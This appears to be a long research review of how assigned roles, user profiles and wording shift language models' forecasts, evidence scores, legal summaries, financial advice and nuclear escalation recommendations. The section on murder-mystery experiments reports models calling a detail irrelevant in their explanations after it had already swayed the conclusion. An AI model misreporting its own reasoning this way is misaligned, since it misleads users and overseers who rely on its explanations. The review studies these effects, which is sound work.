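In one of their results, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8% when it was given a description of a helpful assistant, which the researchers used as a substitute for a social scientist role. A model that had simply lost access to its knowledge should score about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. The same description lowered accuracy by only about 6 points on a group of miscellaneous subjects. Such a large and uneven loss looks more like a problem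 with producing the right answer letter than a general failure to recall facts.

Model size may also matter. Hu and colleagues ran their full comparison only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and acknowledge that they did not test larger ones. Scoring the same models in both ways, with the same roles, would show how much of the loss is real. Until someone does that, the evidence that expert roles generally reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they don't generally improve it.

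### Expert roles and warnings in forecasting

Forecasting is a better test than exam questions for an agency that wants to know whether a new rule will work, because a model may have seen the exam answers during training but can't have seen the outcomes of later events.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B), using 100 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, weather and other subjects. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other prompts added an instruction or changed the wording. The table shows seven of the prompts. Negative changes mean better forecasts.

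| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 13.4 points |
| Superforecaster role | −0.001 | 17.1 points |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 | 11.9 points |
| Start from how often similar events happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

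Only the last two changes had statistically significant effects in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, starting with similar past events led to a statistically significant improvement. The Good Judgment Project taught its human forecasters to do the same.

To see what a change of 0.030 means, suppose an advisor gives the poultry vaccination rule a 60% chance of working, and it works. The Brier score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If the advisor had said 56.4%, the score would have been 0.19, which is worse by 0.030. A change of 0.001, the size of the superforecaster role's effect, is the difference between saying 60% and 60.1%.

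A loss of 3.6 points on one forecast is large for these models because they were not very accurate to begin with. Their average Brier score across all the prompts was about 0.216, only 0.034 better than always forecasting 50%. The Bayesian instruction removed nearly all of that advantage.

The Bayesian instruction apparently did so by making the models overconfident. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 minus the average squared distance of its forecasts from 0.5. Calibrated forecasts as far from 0.5 as those made under the Bayesian instruction would score about 0.19, but the actual score was close to 0.25. Asking a model to use Bayes' rule does not ensure that it puts sensible numbers into the rule.

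The superforecaster role also made forecasts almost 4 points bolder on average, but no more accurate. A client who takes bold forecasts as a sign of skill could therefore trust the advisor more for no good reason.

The warnings had little to correct because the control forecasts were already cautious and the researchers did not plant any anchors in the questions. The experiment shows that a general warning does not improve ordinary forecasts from these models, but it did not test whether the warning would keep a model from anchoring on the minister's hope for 90%.

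In a second experiment, the researchers added two models that reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. A detailed superforecaster role changed the Brier score by −0.002. A multi-step prompt written by human superforecasters made it worse by 0.023.

A role can do more damage when it turns the task into fiction. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) told models that they were superforecasters and gave them recent news. Another version had them write a scene in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event after it has happened. Most models forecast less accurately with the scene. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, for which lower is better, rose from 0.135 to 0.199. The script described the forecasters as people who never get things wrong, which may have encouraged overconfidence. Lu did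 not test a prompt without a role, so the experiment does not show whether the superforecaster role helped.

### Newer models and professional forecasters

Developers have since replaced all the models in Schoenegger's experiments. The closest recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots. In 2025 Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus used software to search for better forecasting prompts. The prompts it found significantly improved the forecasts of the small model GPT-4.1-nano and moderately improved those of GPT-4.1, but did not improve those of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. After a second round of experiments, Wilson's *AI Forecasting in 2026* concluded that the choice of model matters most.

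These experiments optimised whole prompts and did not isolate the effect of the role. The tournaments do not isolate it either. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots with a shared prompt that begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", so there is no group without a role to compare them with.

Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026), a survey of bot makers, gives some evidence about other instructions. Bots that explicitly estimated how often similar events happen did no better than those that did not (a correlation of 0.02, where 0 means no relationship). Asking a model to criticise its own forecast had no clear benefit either (−0.07). The survey covered only about 41 bots, and their makers chose their own methods, so either instruction could still have a moderate effect.

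Forecasting bots have improved rapidly even though assigning them roles has no proven benefit. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

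AI systems have also done well against people outside that tournament. In August 2026, a bot was leading the Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished in the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

ForecastBench, the source of Schoenegger's questions, also compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

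Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment. The benchmark's other questions, generated from economic and other data, don't have this problem, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on them by May.

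An agency can reasonably ask a good AI forecasting system about the poultry rule, but it has little reason to expect a better estimate from telling the system it is a superforecaster. Choosing a stronger model and giving it better evidence would probably improve the estimate more.

### Shifts that average accuracy can hide

A role can change many individual answers and leave the average score almost the same. In Schoenegger's first experiment, the superforecaster role barely changed the average Brier score, but the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.114. If an event happens, that is roughly the difference between a forecast of 60%, which scores 0.16, and one of 48%, which scores about 0.27. A shift of around 12 percentage points on one question was therefore not unusual, and gains on some questions offset losses on others.

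The role itself may not have caused most of those shifts. Asking the model to reread the question, which assigns no role and adds no information, produced a standard deviation of 0.092. A test of a role must therefore compare it with harmless rewordings as well as with the original prompt.

Accuracy scores are also poor at detecting a consistent tilt. Suppose an advisor's forecasts are right on average, and a new role adds 10 percentage points to each one. The advisor's Brier scores would improve for events that happen and worsen for those that don't, making the average worse by only 0.10², or 0.01. In an experiment the size of Schoenegger's, with a standard error of about 0.005, a change that small would probably not be statistically significant. Yet it could raise a forecast for the poultry rule from 55% to 65%, which would reverse the decision in the region that needs more than 60%.

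In Schoenegger's experiment, the superforecaster role did not shift the average forecast, which was 45.3% both with the role and without it. An interest role might shift it, so a test of one needs to compare the forecasts themselves as well as their accuracy.

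## The same evidence read by AI models in different roles

A model told to act as a short seller usually reads a company report more pessimistically than the same model acting as a neutral analyst. Asaad and colleagues measured this shift and how much of it comes from the passages a model sees versus the way it interprets them. They used 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies and twelve open-weight models from five families.

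The models gave each report an evidence score, which was meant to stay neutral, and a personal score, each from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The nine investor roles included a short seller, a risk manager, a long-only investor (who buys shares but never bets against them) and an ESG investor (who must consider environmental, social and governance issues). A neutral analyst role served as the baseline.

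### Three conditions and four measures

For each report, the models saw up to eight short passages that software chose by matching them to a search query. The researchers varied the query and where in the prompt they described the investor's outlook.

| Condition | Passages | Role given to the model | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role affects the search | Chosen with the role in the query | Investor | None |
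| 2. Same passages | Identical for every role | Investor | None |
| 3. Outlook belongs to the user | Identical for every role | Neutral analyst | Investor's outlook |

For each role, the researchers averaged the difference between its evidence score and the neutral analyst's score on the same report. Let a, b and c be the size of that difference in conditions 1, 2 and 3, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Let d be the size of the shift in the personal score in condition 3. The four measures are:

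- Bias = a, the full effect of the role.
- Retention = b/a, the share of the effect that remains when every role sees the same passages.
- Shrinkage = 1 − c/b, the share of the remaining effect that disappears when the outlook becomes the user's.
- Leakage = c/(c + d), the share of the profile's total effect that ends up in the evidence score. It is 0 if only the personal score moves and 0.5 if both scores move equally.

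The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The shrinkage figures are the researchers' own, calculated before rounding.

| Role and matching user profile | a | b | c | Retention | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller; wants downside protection | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 85% | 77% |
| Risk manager; risk-averse | 0.30 | 0.266 | 0.058 | 89% | 78% |
| Long-only investor; seeks long-term growth | 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.013 | 68% | 91% |
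| ESG investor; ESG-focused | 0.07 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 63% | 77% |

Of the short seller's shift of 0.23, giving every role the same passages removes 0.035, describing the outlook as the user's removes another 0.150, and 0.045 remains. If DeepSeek's average leakage of 0.11 held for this pair, the personal score would have moved by about 0.36 while the evidence score moved by 0.045.

### How far the scores moved

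Across these four pairs and all twelve models, the role moved the evidence score by an average of 0.20, a tenth of the full scale. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.02 to 0.40. When every role saw the same passages, an average of 69% of the effect remained, and the median for the short seller was 89%. Most of the role effect therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence.

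The models' scores usually moved in the direction the role favored, as did the judgments of Murrie's forensic experts and Spamann's law students. In the first condition, the long-only role raised the score in all twelve models, and the short-seller role lowered it in eleven. The risk manager role lowered it in ten but raised it in two small Gemma models. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

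The average of 0.20 covers the four pairs with the strongest effects, while the published figures for all nine roles average about 0.12. The choice of pairs can also make a model look more stable than it is. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average, 0.02, but the role of credit analyst, which is not in the four pairs, raised its score by 0.30.

The researchers did not test a harmless rewording of the neutral prompt, but the role of an ordinary retail investor is almost as good a control because it assigns no side. With identical passages, that role moved the score by an average of only 0.03, compared with about 0.27 for the short seller. A general sensitivity to prompt changes therefore can't explain most of the short seller's effect.

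One of the most extreme examples was a Coca-Cola report from October 2023, which disclosed $15.4 billion in cash and similar assets and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion for past years alone. When the role affected which passages the search returned, the long-only investor's evidence score was 1.20 above the short seller's. When both roles read identical passages, the gap was 0.50. The short seller called the tax dispute a major warning and recommended selling, while the long-only investor called it manageable and recommended buying. When the outlook was presented as the user's instead of the model's, the evidence scores were within 0.10 of each other and every recommendation was to hold.

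In this case, the choice of passages accounted for more than half of the original gap. But the researchers picked this report because its gap in the first condition was the largest of all 3,575, so its gap would probably have been smaller in any other condition. The averages are a better guide to what usually causes the difference.

### Movement is not error

These figures show how far a role moved the score from the neutral analyst's, but not which score was better.

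Asaad and colleagues compared the scores with later share prices. For each role, they ranked the reports by evidence score. Over the following year, the companies in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by about 3 percentage points on average. So although the roles moved the scores up or down, the order of the scores still contained useful information. They do not report this figure for the neutral analyst, so the comparison does not show whether roles made the models better or worse at judging companies.

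A role can make a score less useful for one purpose but more useful for another. The risk manager's ranking was almost unrelated to returns, but it was more strongly related than any other role's ranking to how much the share price later fluctuated, which is closer to what a risk manager is supposed to assess.

### Describing the user instead of the model

Moving the outlook from the model's role to the user's profile worked better than the other remedy the researchers tested. For the short seller, it reduced the remaining effect by a median of 73%, with a range of 51% to 87% across models.

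The move itself may not have caused all of this reduction, because the wording changed too. The short-seller role included an instruction to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", while the matching profile only described a user who cares about such things. The third condition also restored the neutral analyst's instruction to "reason only from the evidence shown to you", which the investor roles had replaced. A fairer test would use the same sentences in both places and keep that instruction in every prompt.

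The remedy was also much weaker outside finance. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.1 three other kinds of document and asked how well each supported a stated conclusion, such as the findings of a medical review. They assigned the model roles with different priorities, such as clinician, insurer or patient advocate.

| Documents | Median shift from the role | Median shift from the user profile | Median reduction |
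|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 0.14 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Government reports | 0.024 | 0.014 | 32% |
| Medical trials | 0.114 | 0.101 | 11% |
| Court opinions | 0.012 | 0.013 | 6% |

Asaad and colleagues suggest that a user profile reduces the role effect less when the document leaves less room for interpretation, because there is less bias to remove. That could explain the results for government reports and court opinions, but not for medical trials, where the role had almost as much effect as in finance and the profile removed hardly any of that effect. A food safety agency's evidence on poultry vaccination looks more like the medical trials than like a company report, so the agency shouldn't assume that a user profile would remove most of the role effect.

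A profile can also introduce biases. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request, varying only the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. The models often advised women to ask for less than men. When the researchers instead assigned such identities to the models and gave them exam questions, only 2 of 720 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

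*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports a similar problem with stored user profiles. The profiles changed how models answered tests of emotional understanding, and the answers of several of the better models shifted more for users with disadvantaged backgrounds. The user profile given to an AI advisor should therefore include the goals that matter to the decision and leave out irrelevant personal details.

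### Asking for two scores

The second remedy was to ask for the evidence score and the personal score separately. Leakage averaged 0.19 and ranged from 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B. The user's outlook therefore moved the personal score more than the evidence score in every model, but the separation was incomplete.

The researchers conclude from these figures that asking for two scores reduces leakage in all twelve models. But leakage below 0.5 shows only that the personal score moved more than the evidence score. Testing whether the second score helped would require comparing the evidence score with the answer to a prompt that asked only for that score. In a check on two models, the researchers did vary the output format, and in either format the user profile caused only 16% to 39% as much shift as the role. That supports the first remedy more than the second.

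Leakage can also be low when the evidence score has moved a long way. If the evidence score moves by 0.10 and the personal score by 0.90, leakage is 0.10. If each moves by 0.01, leakage is 0.50, although the evidence score has barely changed. The distance the evidence score moved is therefore a better first check for anyone choosing a model.

With both remedies in place, the remaining shift in DeepSeek-V3.1 was two to four times larger for companies worth less than $10 billion than for those worth more than $50 billion. The model's training data probably included less about the smaller companies, and their reports may follow a less standard format.

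### Legal summaries written for one side

A role can also affect which facts an advisor passes on. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private disputes. The models summarised each criminal case once each as a judge, prosecutor and defence attorney, and once with no role. Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in the decision, labelled each item as good or bad for the defence, and checked whether the summary included it.

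Models assigned the role of attorney included fewer of the facts in their summaries than models assigned the role of judge or no role, even though their summaries were not shorter. In criminal cases, o1 wrote an average of 670 words as a defence attorney and 337 with no role. Much of the extra text was presumably argument.

The researchers measured favouritism as the share of favourable items that a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones. Positive numbers in the table mean favouritism towards the defence. Each cell gives results from two evaluating models, in percentage points.

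| Role in criminal cases | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 and +4.8 | −4.4 and −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 and +3.0 | −7.1 and −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 and +1.9 | −9.3 and −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2 and +4.1 | −2.5 and −3.6 |

The models' legal reasoning matched their assigned sides, with a gap of about seven points between defence attorney and prosecutor. Their summaries of the facts matched less closely, since summaries written with no role favoured the defence more than those written as the defence attorney. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between combinations of models.

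Human readers saw a clearer slant. Three people with Swiss legal training judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but less than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. However, they read only five criminal cases and often disagreed with one another.

It is hard to say that the role caused the slant, because the prompts assigned different tasks as well as different roles. The defence attorney's prompt asked for arguments that would help the client, facts supporting those arguments, and answers to likely objections. The judge's and prosecutor's prompts asked for the facts and the legal arguments, and the prosecutor's also said to consider evidence on both sides. A model that followed these instructions would produce slanted defence summaries even if the word "attorney" had no effect. Researchers could separate the effect of the role from the effect of the tasks by giving the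 attorney's tasks to a model with no role and the judge's tasks to a model in the attorney's role.

A lawyer can reasonably request a one-sided summary, but it becomes a problem when someone else uses it as a neutral record. Even a fair-minded reader would then be misled, like the poultry expert whose file lacked the discouraging study.

### When a model calls a detail irrelevant

A model's explanation may not reveal these effects. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, gave models neutrally worded murder mysteries and added details about gender, race or relationships. All the models showed some bias. Their explanations would describe a detail as irrelevant to the judgment although it had already influenced the conclusion. Even when the conclusion stayed correct, the added details often affected the reasoning.

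Race and gender had relatively little effect, while relationships, especially hostile ones, had more. This difference is hard to interpret because hostility can be a motive for murder, so a detective would have some reason to consider it. The effect is clearly bias only where the story made the relationship irrelevant. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones.

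These details were part of the story and did not tell the model what job to do, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about roles. But it suggests that an agency cannot rely on asking its advisor whether the client's identity affected the estimate. The advisor might deny any effect, apparently sincerely, even if there was one. Changing the client and asking for the estimate again is a much better test.

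### Models do not simply copy human bias

These results resemble those for human experts, which may suggest that models have learned human motivated reasoning as a whole. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested that idea by repeating four political experiments with ten models. The original experiments used cues, such as party endorsements or a warning that participants would have to justify their party affiliation, to push people towards their party's position.

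No model's answers closely followed the human pattern. Giving some of the models demographic personas did not produce it either, though the researchers tried this with only one of the four experiments. Several models left many questions unanswered, and only three of the ten answered enough questions to be analyzed in all four experiments.

Pate and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025), who found that models showed biases resembling motivated reasoning when given personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender. The results may be compatible. A warning about having to justify one's party affiliation gives a person something to defend, but a model has no affiliation to defend unless it is assigned one. A model that doesn't match the human pattern can still give unstable answers, since it can be biased in its own way.

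Personas can change the political opinions a model states. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave 200,000 invented personas to seven open-weight models and had the models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The answers covered 14% to 35% of the test's political range in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 49% in models with at least 70 billion. This suggests that a more capable model may be better at playing a part and therefore more responsive to one. But the experiment measured opinions, so it does not show that personas change how models read evidence.

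### Why a role might change a model's answer

Role effects in models have at least three possible explanations. A model may treat the role as an instruction to favour one side. It may imitate how people in that role write. Or the role may change the model's internal assessment of the evidence, in which case the model would also rely on the new assessment in other tasks.

Much of the evidence fits the first explanation. The short seller's prompt instructed the model to look for problems, and the long-only investor's prompt instructed it to "lean toward identifying upside drivers". The retail investor's prompt gave no such direction and had little effect. Cho's attorney prompts were even more explicit. But Asaad and colleagues also told every model that the evidence score must not depend on its role, so obedience can explain the shift only if models gave more weight to the role's instructions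 than to this one.

In the first condition, the credit analyst role raised the score in eleven of the twelve models, even though it told them to focus on debt and the chance that the company's credit would deteriorate. The models may have been following instructions in another way, by answering "can this company pay its debts?" instead of "is this a good company to own?" A lender mainly needs to be repaid, and most large companies can do that. Either reading was possible because the score wasn't tied to a defined event. Asking for the probability that the share price would beat the market within a year would have left less room for this change.

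Research on models' internal activity offers some support for imitation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and recorded each model's internal activity patterns. The patterns differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the model's usual assistant. Evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far from it.

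Lu and colleagues found nearly the same structure in one base model, a version trained only to predict text. This suggests that models learn about kinds of people from ordinary writing, before anyone trains them to follow instructions. A short-seller role could therefore bring in much of what short sellers typically write. But they did not test whether these patterns change how a model judges evidence, and the base model was processing text written by its assistant-trained version.

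Expert titles rarely improve accuracy, perhaps in part because a model in its usual assistant role already behaves much like an analyst or other professional.

The evidence on the third explanation is mixed, but leans against it for well-known facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. It had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, such as the claim that light waves travel through a substance called the aether.

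With a prompt alone, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, took on the character in every identity check, but the probes showed little sign that it had come to treat the character's false beliefs as true. The role did have a small effect, as the probes marked down other falsehoods on the same topics more than those the character would have believed.

Further training on examples of a character also had little effect on the probe scores. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, it raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05 in the larger model. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.12. The intensively trained model also defended 62% of the false claims when challenged, compared with 14% after the simpler training. A firm that trains a permanent "short seller" model could therefore change the model more deeply than one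 that writes a sentence in a prompt.

These results may not apply to an advisor's estimate. A model has already stored the fact that there is no aether, so it can play Darwin without losing it. But it has no stored answer to whether a new vaccination rule will work, and has to form one while reading the evidence, with the role already in the prompt. The role could then affect the only assessment the model makes. The probes are also limited, because they may partly detect how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

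For prompted roles, following instructions and imitation are the better-supported explanations, and they probably work together. The prompt "You are a short seller" both implies a task and suggests a style of writing. No experiment described here separates these two explanations or rules out the possibility that the role changes how the model assesses new evidence.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

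A researcher could test the effects of the job title and its accompanying instructions separately. One group of prompts would say only "you are a short seller", another would tell a neutral analyst to look for hidden liabilities, and a third would do both. If the instruction alone produced nearly the whole shift, the model would mainly be following instructions. A similar shift from the title alone would make it more likely that the model was imitating short sellers, though it might still be inferring an instruction from the title.

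The researcher could also ask a neutral model to predict what a typical short seller would say about each report. If a model in the short-seller role is imitating short sellers, its scores should be similar to those predictions, including any mistakes predicted for short sellers.

Another test is to put the role after the evidence. In the experiment by Asaad and colleagues, the role came first. Most language models process text from left to right, so a role placed last cannot change how the model has already processed the evidence. If the shift disappeared in this order, the role would have been affecting how the model processed the passages. If the shift remained, the role could be acting when the model draws on the passages to write its answer. In the negotiation experiment by Babcock and colleagues, people were less biased when they learned their side last, but models may not behave the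 same way.

A researcher could test whether the role changed the model's assessment by ending the role and asking the model, in the same conversation, to make a different decision based on the same evidence. For example, a model that had scored Coca-Cola as a short seller could be told that the role is over and asked for the probability that the company will lose its tax case. If the model had only been playing a part, it should return to the neutral answer. If it did not, the reason could still be a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answer, so the researcher should also test a second group in which that answer is attributed to someone else. Truth probes trained on forecasts with known outcomes, instead of settled facts, could then show whether the model's internal assessment had also changed.

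## High-stakes and policy advice from AI when the client or the wording changes

A model's recommendation can change even when the model has nothing to estimate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, researchers told seven models the probability of a good outcome and varied only how the prompt expressed it.

The 240 scenarios cover health, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model receives one version in a fresh conversation and answers yes, no or uncertain.

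### Gain and loss wording

The gain and loss wordings led to different recommendations in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, in 1,301 comparisons. In another 681, the answer went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together, these two shifts made up about 92% of the changes, and both made the advice more cautious when the prompt mentioned failure. McNeil's physicians shifted in the same direction when they were given mortality rates.

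The low rate of reversals isn't very reassuring. "Uncertain" lies between "yes" and "no," so a small framing effect can shift a model's answer by one step, while a reversal takes an effect large enough to shift it by two. A one-step shift can still matter, since a user who hears "no" instead of "uncertain" may drop the plan.

Some of the changes may be defensible. Unlike the agency considering the poultry rule, a model advising on the startup lacks information about how much the user could gain, so it has to estimate, and the wording may affect the estimate. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may also be hinting at doubts.

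GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of comparisons, while the other six models ranged from 22% to 33%. These rankings may not be stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full benchmark, but in a follow-up with more conversational prompts, Gemini's rate was 14% and Claude's was 32%. The follow-up used only 32 scenarios, so the choice of scenarios may explain part of the change.

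Some changes could also be due to chance, so in the follow-up the researchers gave three models each prompt three times. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it differed. Randomness alone would account for only about a fifth of the disagreement between wordings.

### Restating probabilities in a standard form

The researchers tried two remedies on the conversational prompts. One added an instruction to identify the probabilities of success and failure before giving advice, and to ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms. The other replaced the original statement with a sentence giving both probabilities.

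| Comparison | Recommendations that differed |
|---|---|
| Gain and loss wording, no remedy | 34.2% |
| Gain and loss wording, with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% |
| Same wording repeated, no remedy | 7.1% |

The instruction removed only about a third of the changes, though it worked better than Babcock and Loewenstein's warning to human negotiators.

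The standard sentence looks far more effective because the test made its success almost certain. The gain and loss versions both became the same sentence, which gave a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The model therefore received two identical prompts, and the remaining 6.7% is how often its answers to them differed.

The remedy is still useful because an agency wants the same facts to reach its advisor in the same form. But a person or program first has to find every probability in a user's message and calculate its complement, which is harder in a long briefing than in a template. The experiment did not test this step. The standard sentence also puts success first. Putting failure first would show whether the order still affects a model's advice when both numbers are stated.

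### Nuclear advice to different countries

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) changed the client by inserting real countries into 151 scenarios that experts had written about unnamed states. About half the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis. In one, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half the acting state's nuclear arsenal.

The prompt described each model as an advisor on nuclear decision-making. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. The table shows how often they recommended either nuclear option.

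| Acting state | Average of eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| India | 11% | 6% | 16% |
| Israel | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| China | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| France | 17% | 9% | 27% |
| Russia | 17% | 11% | 28% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% | 35% |
| North Korea | 31% | 14% | 55% |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its escalation answers.

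Changing the client affected some models much more than others. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear option in 55% of its answers when advising North Korea and 13% when advising the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 14% and 8% of its answers, and its highest rate was for Pakistan.

### Is a different answer for North Korea a bias?

Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because states have different nuclear policies and a good advisor would take those policies into account. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China's policy is not to use nuclear weapons first. When the researchers reviewed a small sample of responses, a quarter of those written for China mentioned that policy.

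Doctrine doesn't explain the whole ranking, since the models recommended nuclear options for China slightly more often than for the United States, despite China's policy. Military strength might explain the difference, because a country with powerful conventional forces has less need to make nuclear threats.

The models didn't treat North Korea as more aggressive in every situation. In scenarios about stopping another state's nuclear programme, they recommended the most forceful option less often for North Korea (7% of answers) than for the United States (9%) or Israel (22%). Israel has bombed nuclear sites in other countries, so the models may have been drawing on each country's record. This explanation leaves open whether an advisor should recommend something because the client has done it before.

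A cleaner test would give every state the same arsenal, conventional forces and doctrine in the prompt, and change only its name. Any remaining gap would be much harder to defend. The researchers could also ask the model separately for factual estimates, such as the probability that the adversary will stop its attacks if threatened. As with the two regions considering the poultry rule, this would help show whether changing the client changed the model's factual estimates or only its advice. The estimates could still reasonably vary, because some states' threats are more credible than others'.

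The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models generally recommended more forceful action to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia, whereas the United States has the lowest rate in the nuclear benchmark.

These results can both be right, because the 2025 escalation figures cover military force in general, while the nuclear figures leave out conventional force. A country with a strong conventional military might sensibly get more advice to use it and less advice to make nuclear threats. But the models and scenarios also changed between the two benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of force.

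### Adding a sentence about survival

The nuclear benchmark also tested framing sentences. In one version of the escalation prompts, analysts warned of a threat to the country's survival and some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Another version combined the warning with a tactical strike, which uses a less powerful weapon.

Across the eight models, these additions changed the share of nuclear recommendations by −1.3 to +8.3 percentage points. The strategic version significantly raised the share in three models, and the tactical version did so only in DeepSeek-V3.2. By comparison, replacing the United States with North Korea raised the average by more than 21 points.

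These sentences add information, unlike frames such as "60% succeed" and "40% fail", which describe the same result. An advisor who learns that a country may not survive has a reason to reconsider, so a changed answer does not show bias. If the warning should have mattered, the small changes in most models' answers could even be a weakness. The survival warning never appeared without a proposed strike, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

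### Run-to-run instability

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The share was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

If every prompt were equally unstable, full agreement on 43% of them would mean that a model gave its most common answer about 84% of the time (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). Someone who asked only once would get a different answer about one time in six, with no sign that it was unusual.

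Detecting a role effect in a single scenario therefore takes many runs. If a model recommends a nuclear option 10% of the time for one client and 31% of the time for another, a tester would need about 28 runs per client for the expected gap to equal two standard errors. With five runs per client, the tester could easily see no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction.

Randomness depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next word. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while the gain-loss researchers used 0. The lower temperature probably helps explain why repeated answers disagreed so much less in the gain-loss test, though that test also offered fewer options.

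In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write about de-escalation strategies before acting cut it by 57%.

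The reductions are large, but they come from one small model, and the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Telling a model to think about de-escalation also indicates which answer the user wants, so telling it to think about showing resolve might raise the score just as easily.

A low temperature can also hide uncertainty. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of runs and each of the other options less often, a temperature near zero could make it recommend the threat almost every time. Consistent models are also not necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation prompts and recommended nuclear use most often.

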